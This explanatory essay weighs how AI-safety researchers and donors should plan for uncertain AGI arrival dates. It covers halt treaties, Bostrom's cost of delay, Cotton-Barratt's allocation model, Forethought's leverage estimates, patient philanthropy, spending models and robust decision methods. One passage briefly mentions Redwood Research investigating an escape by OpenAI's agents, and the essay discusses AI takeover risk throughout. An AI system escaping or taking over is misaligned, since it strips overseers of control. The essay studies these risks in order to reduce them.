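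A participant in the online discussion of Plan A gave a similar reason for its more modest aim. Plan A expects any slowdown treaty to fall apart eventually, so it would use the time to get alignment research ahead of AI capabilities. For a supporter of amplification, a treaty that might fail within 15 years is worth little unless alignment researchers use the time well.

A short halt would be more useful if the slow work started now. A reader of MIRI's announcement suggested building up the field of mind uploading before any pause, so that trained researchers would be ready when it began. There would be no hurry if the pause were sure to last indefinitely, but the reader expected it to be limited or fragile. Starting early would save the years needed to train researchers, but it wouldn't shorten the time children need to grow up.

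Governments could also make a halt harder to reverse by dismantling the chips and the factories that produce them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that then broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep chips under supervision, partly because this is politically easier and partly so that people can keep using safe AI.

In the discussion of Plan A, one participant saw a danger in dismantling the industry. By 2040 people might have learned to live without advanced chips while governments argued endlessly about how to restart AI safely. Meanwhile a secret project with 100,000 chips might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient. Such a project would give its owners a much bigger advantage if everyone else had given up their chips.

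### The cost of waiting

Bostrom asks whether people alive today should want a 30-year halt, even if one could be achieved. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to having risky heart surgery when refusing the operation is also dangerous.

In his simplest model, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, provided the launch doesn't kill everyone. If the chance of disaster is *x*, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

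(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. When Bostrom allows for delays that make AI safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

Under the same assumptions, if about one person in 40 dies each year, about 47% of the people alive at the start of a 30-year halt would survive to its end. Even if the halt removed all the danger, it would give the people alive at the start a longer life expectancy than an immediate launch only if the launch carried a risk of disaster above about 51%. Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider disaster almost certain, would still choose the halt. By this measure, someone who puts the risk at 10% would reject it, although Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough for their treaty.

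Much of this disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays can be worth it when future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

### Where to stop

Bostrom often favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Some supporters of the slow plans have a different reason to stop late. AI just short of the danger point might do much of the work on emulation or amplification, so a halt at that point could be shorter. The reader who wanted to build up the uploading field also asked whether developers could make AI superhuman at neuroscience but not at everything else.

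Strong AI might save more time on some plans than on others. It might reduce the five to ten years of laboratory work on genetic amplification to two, but the children would still need about 25 years to grow up, so the plan would take about 27 years instead of 30 to 35. It might speed up emulation more, since much of that work is analyzing scans and building models, although it could not speed up the laboratory experiments as much.

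Scher and colleagues reject delaying a halt because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which would require far more intrusive inspections. A model that can automate AI research would also help a secret project make up for its lack of chips. Their treaty allows narrow AI for particular uses, which might include analyzing brain scans. This could provide some of the help the slow plans need without a more powerful general model.

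Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible. In November, his group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. Governments that wanted to halt development just before then would therefore have about a year to agree, and they would have to guess how close they could safely get.

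## How should effort and money be divided between early and late arrival?

People who can't delay AI, and don't know when it will arrive, have to choose which dates to prepare for. The most likely date isn't necessarily the best choice, because an hour of work may do much more good if AI comes at one time than at another. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to measure this difference for the Future of Humanity Institute. He compared "AI soon", roughly human-level AI within 20 years (by 2035), with "AI later", 20 to 70 years away. He left out anything beyond 70 years because work done in 2015 would probably matter less by then.

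### Why an unlikely date can deserve a lot of work

Cotton-Barratt starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard AI safety is. Suppose it might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. A field that does 100 researcher-years of work before AI arrives then has a 25% chance of success, one that does 1,000 has a 50% chance, and one that does 10,000 has a 75% chance. Each step adds 25 percentage points, but the first takes 900 more researcher-years and the second takes 9,000. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth about a tenth as much in a field that will do ten times as much work in total. In general, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work *x*, so the value of a little more work is proportional to 1/*x*.

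If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on safety by then, and one more hour adds little. If it comes early, nobody but the people working now can help. Cotton-Barratt's first formula compares the direct value of a little extra work in the two cases, with S for soon and L for later:

value(S) / value(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives, and *r* is the total work people will do on the problem before then. The last fraction is upside down because of the 1/*x* rule.

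This formula ignores the fact that work attracts more work. A second one assumes that each field grows exponentially, so anyone who makes a field 1% bigger today leaves it 1% bigger whenever AI arrives. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra 1% improves the chance of success by the same amount in a small field as in a large one, and the arrival date drops out. What counts is how big a percentage one unit of work adds today, which depends on *h*, the work people have already done:

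value(S) / value(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues to guess the inputs. Eight of them estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and he had five estimates for each of the others.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
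| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The median guesses put the odds of early rather than late arrival at 0.22, which means about an 18% chance that AI arrives by 2035, provided it arrives within the 70 years. For direct work, they give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour spent on early arrival was worth about three times as much as an hour spent on late arrival. For growth alone, they give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so recruiting people and attracting attention was worth about one and a half times as much for late arrival as for early arrival.

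He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The second assumes the fields keep growing exponentially until AI arrives, which favors later dates. He concluded that neither case was worth vastly more, so a very good opportunity in one would usually beat an ordinary opportunity in the other, and that the field should perhaps do somewhat more for early arrival. The guesses are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. Direct work on early arrival is worth about an eighth as much as work on late arrival with the lowest guess for every input, and about 150 times as much with the highest.

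### The same sums with shorter forecasts

If AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as after, the first ratio rises from 0.22 to 1. Direct work on early arrival is then worth 15 times as much as work on late arrival, and even under the growth model, early arrival has a 3 to 1 advantage.

With the other medians unchanged, direct work should be aimed at early arrival once the probability of early arrival passes about 6%, but growth should be aimed at it only above 25%. The median guess in 2015 was 18%, which is between these thresholds, so the best date to prepare for depended on the kind of work. Someone whose median arrival date is 2038, like Ord, probably puts the chance of early arrival above both thresholds.

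But the other inputs have changed since 2015 too. Much of today's safety research is about language models and will be most useful if AI arrives soon. If people have now done twice as much work for early arrival as for late, the last ratio in the table falls from 3 to 0.5, and at even odds the growth model favors late arrival again, by 2 to 1. Shorter forecasts strengthen the case for working on early arrival by making it more probable, but they also draw more people to that work, which can partly offset the case for adding more.

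In 2015 Cotton-Barratt expected people to neglect early arrival, mainly because they hate looking silly. Anyone who spent twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening would probably seem, in hindsight, to have wasted that time. He also warned that a large programme built around early arrival might discredit the field if the expected date passed without it. Fear of embarrassment deters people less now that the heads of AI companies forecast early arrival themselves.

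### Do early scenarios deserve extra weight?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. In June 2026 Trevor Levin summarized two of his reasons in the newsletter Multiplier. The first is that early arrival is more neglected. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem, and existing projects will have time to produce results. The second is that work for early arrival is easier to target, because less will have changed by then.

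Levin applied this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He assumed the degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. He also used Greenblatt's rough estimate of how the importance of decisions about AI is spread over time, with 15% falling before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later.

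Someone who skips the degree works through years worth 15 + 45 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 points but has 1.4 times the effect on the next 45, which is worth 63, so taking the degree is slightly better. Levin then tripled the weight of the years before 2029, arguing that one person can make more difference in them. That makes skipping the degree worth 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, while taking it is still worth 63.

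He adapted the factor of three from answers to a different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, and said it might be totally wrong. The exact factor hardly matters in this example, since any factor above 1.2 reverses the decision. The benefit of the degree matters much more. If the degree doubled the person's effectiveness, the two choices would tie even with the factor of three.

People also argue that early arrival deserves more work because it is more dangerous, but whether that follows depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose some piece of work raises the odds of a good outcome by a tenth. A 50% chance of a good outcome would rise by about 2.4 percentage points. A 95% chance would rise by only 0.4 points, because there was little danger left to remove, and a 5% chance by only about 0.5 points, because the work is nowhere near enough. Someone who expects a 50% chance of disaster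 from early arrival and 5% from late arrival should therefore put more effort into early arrival. Someone who expects 95% and 50% also thinks early arrival is riskier, but should put more effort into late arrival, since they would think the world's best hope is for AI to come late.

A more practical argument is that people have to prepare for early arrival now, but can prepare for late arrival later if AI hasn't arrived by then. This works for research that a team can finish in a year or two, but not for the slow plans, because a field that needs 20 years to grow before 2045 can't start in 2040. Many people who work on AI safety are young, and they will also have more influence if AI arrives late enough for them to become senior.

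Supporters of early-arrival work reply that most of it will still be useful if AI comes late, and that the researchers who do it will gain skills they can apply to other problems. Research for late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early, because it depends on guesses about what AI will look like after another decade or two of change. This seems right for technical research, but not for efforts to win over particular companies or politicians.

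### How good is the future that people save?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor also point out that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is a good one, and that how good it is may depend on when AI arrives. They compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

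Assuming that no AI takes over, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them to get the chance of a future close to the best possible one. Each probability after the first is conditional on good outcomes in the rows above it. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
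| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures in how people reflect on their values and reconcile them | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 16%, but Forethought gives 14%. Either way, both authors rate 2035 highest. They think very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, since AI would improve quickly and institutions would have little time to react. Later arrival gives China a better chance of leading, which they expect would concentrate power more.

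All of these numbers are guesses. Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the fourth row. The first two rows alone make 2035 only about 4% better than 2027 on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. Nearly all of the 30% to 50% advantage they report for 2035 comes from the rows about values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. They say 2027 might have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day.

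The framework is more useful than the numbers. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if full automation came in 2035. On these figures, the researcher would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could well exceed that threshold.

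If full automation arrives very soon, donors probably can't put tens of billions of dollars to good use, because organisations would not have time to hire and train enough people. If it takes longer, donors can increase their giving gradually and may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. Forethought therefore estimates that efforts to prevent AI takeover have the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. People who do the work themselves have the most leverage toward the near end of that range, and donors toward the far end.

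Work on problems other than AI takeover, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, does good only if humanity keeps control of AI. MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to keep control if AI comes later, because more people will have worked on preventing takeover by then and AI will probably improve more slowly. They are unsure whether work on these other problems also becomes easier with time, but tentatively recommend that people doing it prepare for AI to arrive in 10 years or more.

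The better year to target depends on both leverage and the probability of arrival. Suppose the researcher could reduce the risk by 2 points in 2027 and 1 point in 2035, and the future is worth 1.5 times as much in 2035. Leverage is then a third higher in 2027. But if the researcher thinks arrival is twice as likely in 2035, that year is the better target.

### Saving was a slow plan too

Donors can invest their money now and decide later whether to spend it on early or late arrival. Around 2020, a serious movement to do this grew up in the same circles as AI safety, and it relied on having plenty of time.

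*Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' …* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with the leading theorist of patient philanthropy, an economist at Oxford. Trammell noted that American shares had returned more than 7% a year over the previous century. At that rate money roughly doubles every decade, so $1,000 becomes about $1 million in a hundred years. Later donors will also know more. Two hundred years ago nobody could have paid for anti-malarial bed nets, because the nets did not exist and nobody knew about germs. It would also be a coincidence if money could do more good today than at any other time in history.

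He compared patience to buying land subject to a hundred-year lease. The lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land, so a buyer who doesn't mind waiting a century can have the land from then on for the remaining 10%. Similarly, patient donors can let others decide what happens soon and buy a large share of influence over the distant future.

Wiblin and colleagues put several objections to him. War or revolution might destroy a fund meant to last for centuries, or its trustees might start serving themselves. A fund that stayed faithful to its founder's wishes might be just as bad, like the Rhodes Scholarships, whose first charter limited them to white Christian men. Humanity might also destroy itself before anyone spent the money.

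AGI makes that last possibility much more pressing. Suppose money is useless for AI safety once AGI arrives, and that until then the chance of it arriving within the next year stays constant. If a fund earns 7% a year, waiting a year raises its expected value only if that chance is below about 6.5%, or even odds of AGI within about ten years. If the chance is 2%, or even odds within 34 years, the fund gains almost 5% in expected value for each year it waits. This calculation leaves out changes in what the money can buy, but it shows why saving looked reasonable for AI safety under the usual forecasts of 2020 and looks much worse to anyone whose median forecast is 2030.

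Trammell's case was about philanthropy in general. A later defense, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, leaves open whether his case applies to existential risk, since nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing such risks changes over time. Even the most patient donors did not want to save everything. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* quotes Benjamin Todd, who thought they might spend half a percent of their money each year instead of 4%.

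### A model of how fast to spend

In 2022 a more detailed model of spending on AI risk appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save.

Savings grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Spending has sharply diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget in a given year produces only about 1.23 times as much research. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, while influence loses half its value in about three years as new companies and competitors appear. Influence also gets more expensive, and eventually costs 50 times as much as it did in 2015.

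Research and influence together make up the world's "preparedness", which determines the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t*. This chance, *Q*(*t*), follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model looks for the spending plan with the highest value of

∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the forecast for AGI and *d*, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The table gives the best average yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

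| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

AI safety donors were spending at most about 3%, according to the model's creators, which was below the best rate under every forecast in the table. A hard problem raises the best rate if AGI is near but lowers it if AGI is distant. If AGI is expected in 2030, the funder must reach the steep part of the curve quickly. If AGI is expected in 2050, the funder can get there more cheaply by letting its savings grow first.

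Choosing the right spending rate mattered less than these differences suggest. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best plan improved the chance of success by 39% in relative terms in the medium case with AGI expected in 2030, but by under 2% in the hard case with AGI expected in 2050. One reader thought even a 35% improvement might be small compared with the effects of other mistakes donors make.

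The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, most of them guesses. It leaves out safety research funded by others, which its creators considered its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far away. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it can't account for the halt that MIRI now wants. A reviewer found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a clear warning of AGI depended on whether the user entered dollars or millions of dollars. The creators replied that the main results assumed no such spending.

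Donors' money was also at risk. The model's estimate of what they had available included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, which was more than half of the total before it was narrowed to the share for AI safety. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. A plan to save for 30 years has to withstand losses like this, which donors could not have predicted from any forecast of AGI.

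### The money that is about to arrive

Large donors have since begun to give faster, though not mainly because of the model or a date for AGI. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, were speeding up their giving overall. Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster. It also expects other donors to bring much more money in the coming years, so it would rather fund the best projects now and help organisations grow enough to use the later money. The $3.5 billion is for global health, mostly malaria, so it doesn't show how fast the same donors are spending on AI safety.

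The expected new money comes largely from AI itself. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic did so in November. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, with a $36 million grant. It is also looking for people to found ambitious new safety organisations through *Project Tailwind*.

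Newly rich people may not give their money away soon. Wealthy Americans tend to donate only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026). Financial advisers encourage Anthropic employees to use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them wait as long as they like to pass the money on. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) therefore urges individuals to give quickly, while many projects still lack money and before larger donors arrive.

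### Should donors wait for the intelligence explosion?

In 2026 MacAskill revived the case for saving, this time because AGI might be close. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, rather than treating AGI as a deadline. By then investments might have grown by 10 to 100 times. Donors could also pay for AI systems to research neglected subjects, so a shortage of qualified people would no longer limit what donors could fund. They might need to save for only a few years, rather than the centuries Trammell's fund needed.

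A participant in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) suggests that investors would earn about 30 times their money if AI and its suppliers grew from 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it. But today's shareholders might earn far less, because an industry can also grow by raising money from new investors, who would then own much of the gain.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that in a draft MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of its money before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks 30% to 50% would be better, mainly because the other future donors already own AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects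 from others will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

This is Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* rule applied to money. If a donor's influence depends on its share of the total, a rise in AI stocks that benefits all donors equally leaves that influence unchanged, but the arrival of new donors reduces it, which favors giving now. The argument is weaker for donors as a group. If they all waited, they would have ten times as much to spend, though under the logarithmic rule that would be worth much less than ten times as much.

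Manifund also points out that a new organisation needs time to work out what to do and to earn people's trust, and that money can't speed this up much. MacAskill shares this worry, and says his argument might fail if giving money away well takes years of experience that even unlimited AI labor could not shorten. Donors who wait would then reach the intelligence explosion with huge sums and nobody who knew how to use them. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and favors spending now on things that would make it easier to give more later.

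A reader of *Contra MacAskill* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called MacAskill's position "bonkers" and argued that either the money will come too late to prevent disaster, or things will be going well and there will be plenty of it. Another comment there traces the disagreement to a difference in values. MacAskill thinks possible futures differ so much in quality that steering toward the best ones matters more than reducing the risk of extinction, and that the intelligence explosion may be the best time to steer. The case for spending soon is much stronger for a donor who mainly wants to prevent a takeover, because most of that work has to be done before dangerous systems exist.

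Holding AI shares also ties a donor's wealth to one kind of future. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value within two years. Claude put the chance at 10%, and one person he consulted would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in that world. That may be true of emergency work on current systems. But a crash would probably also mean that AGI was further away, which would give slower plans, such as training researchers, amplifying intelligence or emulating a brain, a chance to finish. Donors who had saved for those plans in AI shares would have lost most of the money they meant to spend on them.

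## What makes a plan hold up when the forecast is wrong?

In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the field should prepare for the whole range of dates when AGI might arrive, because informed people disagree about the date by decades. A donor who puts everything into AI shares and a researcher who studies only today's language models are betting that AGI will come soon. Ord thinks the field as a whole shouldn't make that bet, or the opposite one. He wants it to do somewhat more for early arrival than the probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. He also wants it to keep some slow projects going, because they can achieve so much if there is time.

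In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gave the example of a town whose experts disagree about when its volcano will erupt. Some say it may erupt within a year, while others say it could be ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if it does nothing else and the eruption comes in ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks. A mayor who picks the most convenient date is making a mistake, even though some experts find that date credible. Waiting for agreement is no better, since Ord doubts that AI experts will agree until AI is already transforming the world.

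He thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that advanced AI arrives early, while people in AI safety may have gone from guarding against that possibility to planning as if it will happen. He admits this is only an impression, since it is hard to know what the whole field is working on. He was particularly frustrated by people who say that everyone should do only work that will be useful within a year. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had not heard anyone go that far.

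### A later arrival in a different world

Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the politicians, companies and technology will be much the same as today. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. The leading AI companies may have collapsed, and AI may use a design that nobody has invented yet, since the transformer is only about nine years old. China will have had 13 years under American chip export limits to build its own chip industry, so the limits may have helped it. China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips.

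Politics could change just as much. If AI has put more than a tenth of workers out of a job, politicians may want to slow it down for that reason alone, and safety advocates will no longer need to look for rules that barely affect AI companies. Ord also expects governments to be more likely to lead AI development by then, because voters who believed someone was about to create a successor to *Homo sapiens* would be very unlikely to leave that to a company.

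Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit today's companies and officials, and to be more open to ideas that couldn't work yet. For example, a European AI project would be pointless if AI were two years away, but might be very important if it were ten. He also says people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is now in charge, or to say things that will discredit them if AGI comes late. He suggests listing the projects people would wish someone had started if AGI turned out to be 10 or 15 years away.

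But these changes are also a reason to doubt slow plans. The more the world changes by 2035, the more likely a plan begun now is to solve the wrong problem. A slow plan is safer if it depends on few details of today's world. More intelligent researchers would be useful under almost any government and with almost any kind of AI, whereas a long study of how current language models work might not be.

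### How much better does a slow plan have to be?

Suppose a plan is useless unless it finishes before AGI arrives. If it has a 50% chance of finishing in time, its success must be twice as valuable as that of a plan certain to finish for the two to be equally worth pursuing. If it has a 10% chance, its success must be ten times as valuable. Ord's essay breaks Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast down by presidential term, so these figures are easy to work out for several plans.

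| Forecast | When the plan finishes | Chance that it finishes in time | How many times as valuable it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Kokotajlo | In 25 years | 10% | 10 |
| Ord | In 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50% | 2 |

Genetic amplification would need slightly more than 25 years. Ord gives no figure for a 25-year plan, but his forecast leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives after 2038 and a 10% chance that it takes more than 100 years. The chance that it takes more than 25 years seems to be about 30%, so on his forecast a 25-year plan must be roughly three times as valuable, rather than ten. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes 5 to 10 years would still find it the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival.

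A very slow plan's chance of finishing in time depends on the late end of the forecast, which is the least reliable part. Ord told 80,000 Hours that by July, Kokotajlo put only a 10% chance on arrival after 2040. A 14-year plan then had the same chance of finishing in time as a 25-year plan had in March. Wiblin suspected that Kokotajlo's group had thought much harder about early arrival than late arrival. He also couldn't tell whether the late dates reflected slow technical progress or something like a war that destroys civilization, which would end the slow plans too.

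Ord also objected that some people forecast when developers *could* build transformative AI rather than when they *will*. If governments halt development, these people may say their forecast still holds, but slow plans will have the time they need. Suppose a forecast that ignores halts gives a 25-year plan a 10% chance of finishing, and there is an independent 10% chance of a halt that lasts long enough. The plan then has a 19% chance of finishing, so it needs to be only about five times as valuable as a plan that is certain to finish to be equally worthwhile.

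This simple sum leaves out that the slow plan might fail for technical reasons even with enough time, and that few quick plans are certain to finish. It also leaves out how few people work on AI safety now, which makes quick work more valuable. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. But people can abandon a slow plan halfway and spend the rest of the money on something else, so they risk less than its full cost.

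A plan can also change its own deadline. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads a project to find a fundamentally different way of aligning AI, with better guarantees. Ord thinks governments considering a delay would be more likely to agree to one if Bengio's team had a credible method by then, because they could still expect to get AI's benefits safely later.

### Three rules, three answers

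Some planners try not to rely on one set of probabilities. Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation studies decisions under "deep uncertainty", where experts don't know or can't agree on the probabilities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

In a method called robust decision making, analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, change the plan, and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

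A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A donor can pay for emergency safeguards on current AI, for training new researchers, or for intelligence amplification. The invented scores below show how much good each option does if AGI arrives in a given period.

| Option | By 2030 | 2031 to about 2050 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency safeguards | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Training researchers | 4 | 6 | 8 |
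| Intelligence amplification | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying each score by the probability of its period and adding the results. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives the three periods probabilities of about 50%, 40% and 10%. Safeguards then score 7.2, training 5.2 and amplification 3, so the donor should pay for safeguards. Ord's forecast is closer to 20%, 50% and 30%. Safeguards then score 5.1, training 6.2 and amplification 9, so the donor should choose amplification, which scored worst on Kokotajlo's forecast.

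Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one for the date AGI actually arrives. If AGI comes late, safeguards fall 28 points short of amplification and training falls 22 short. Amplification's worst case is early arrival, when it falls 10 points short of safeguards. The rule therefore favors amplification, whatever the forecast.

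A donor could also choose the option with acceptable results in the most periods. If a score of 4 is acceptable, training passes in all three periods, safeguards in two, and amplification in one.

The answers depend heavily on the guesses. If amplification scores 15 instead of 30 in the late period, training becomes the best choice both on Ord's forecast and under the regret rule. If the donor requires a score of 5 instead of 4, training and safeguards tie, with two passes each.

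Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared rules like these in a simple model of a lake that can safely absorb some pollution but may suffer lasting damage beyond an unknown threshold. They tried three ways of making a plan robust: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, seeking acceptable results in a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust plans may be better than the plan with the highest expected value if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

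The donor in the example can also combine the three options. If four-fifths of the money goes to safeguards and one-fifth to amplification, the scores are 8, 4 and 7.6, all acceptable. On Kokotajlo's forecast, this mixture has an expected value of 6.4, which is better than training. The calculation assumes that a fifth of the money buys a fifth of the benefit, which may be too optimistic for a project that can't start without a large laboratory. Still, combining two plans can make up for the dates at which each would do badly alone.

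Ord recommends the same approach for people's careers. A government should prepare for every plausible date, but most individuals should specialize in whatever they are well placed to do. He gave the same answer to Greenblatt, who thinks most people should focus on early arrival and gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating its own research within five years. Ord agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's reasons but denied that they apply to everyone. He gave the example of someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post in AI policy by 2035. On Ord's forecast, there is perhaps a 60% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, so the career has about a 30% chance of working out in time, which may still be better than anything else this person could do.

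### Feeling like a chump

Ord thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if AI arrived first. If he had finished another book and transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it, he would regret having written it. But he thinks people should choose by expected value, not by whether they might "feel like a chump". He told 80,000 Hours that "no textbook on rationality" recommends deciding by how you might feel.

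Textbooks teach the rule of smallest worst-case regret, but it measures something different from the feeling Ord describes. The formal rule counts missed opportunities as well as wasted work, so it favors amplification in the example, even though amplification is the option most likely to make the donor feel foolish. People mostly feel foolish about wasted work. If AGI arrives in 2055, few donors will be ashamed of having paid for sensible safeguards in 2027, even if amplification would have done far more good.

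The fear of looking silly also depends on what other people believe at the time, so it is a poor guide to which work is worth doing. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected it to stop people from preparing for early arrival, while Ord now sees it stopping them from starting slow projects.

The formal rule is also seriously flawed because it ignores probabilities. It would choose amplification in the example even if the chance of late arrival were only one in a thousand. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university course notes, corrects this by multiplying each regret by the probability of that future and choosing the option with the smallest total. In the notes' own example, the option with the smallest worst-case regret is different from the one with the smallest average regret. The corrected rule always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

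Ord is therefore right to reject worst-case regret, at least for anyone who has some idea of the probabilities. The rule of acceptable results is more useful, because it can protect a planner who is confident in the wrong forecast. But it gives likely and unlikely dates equal weight, and splitting one period into two can change which plan ranks highest. It works best as a check on how badly the plan with the highest expected value would do if the forecast were wrong.

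### Agreeing in advance when to change course

A plan does not have to suit every date if the people running it can change it in time. Dutch water planners use one way of doing this, called adaptive pathways. They list the measures they could take, work out when each would stop being good enough, and decide which could follow it. They also agree on warning signs. A town might raise its dike a little now, reserve land for a higher one, and start building when the sea reaches an agreed level. If the higher dike takes ten years to build, the warning sign has to come at least ten years before the town needs that dike.

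*Supporting DMDU*, by Kwakkel and Haasnoot, breaks the many related methods into common building blocks so that analysts can assemble a method to suit their own problem. AI planners would probably need to assemble their own, because AI improves much faster than the sea rises. In the six months to August 2026, for example, Claude went from leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development to leading 26%. The staff of a slow project might have agreed at the start of that period to switch to emergency work when the share reached 25%. If they then needed a year to retrain, they would not be ready until August 2027, when Claude might be leading most of the company's research.

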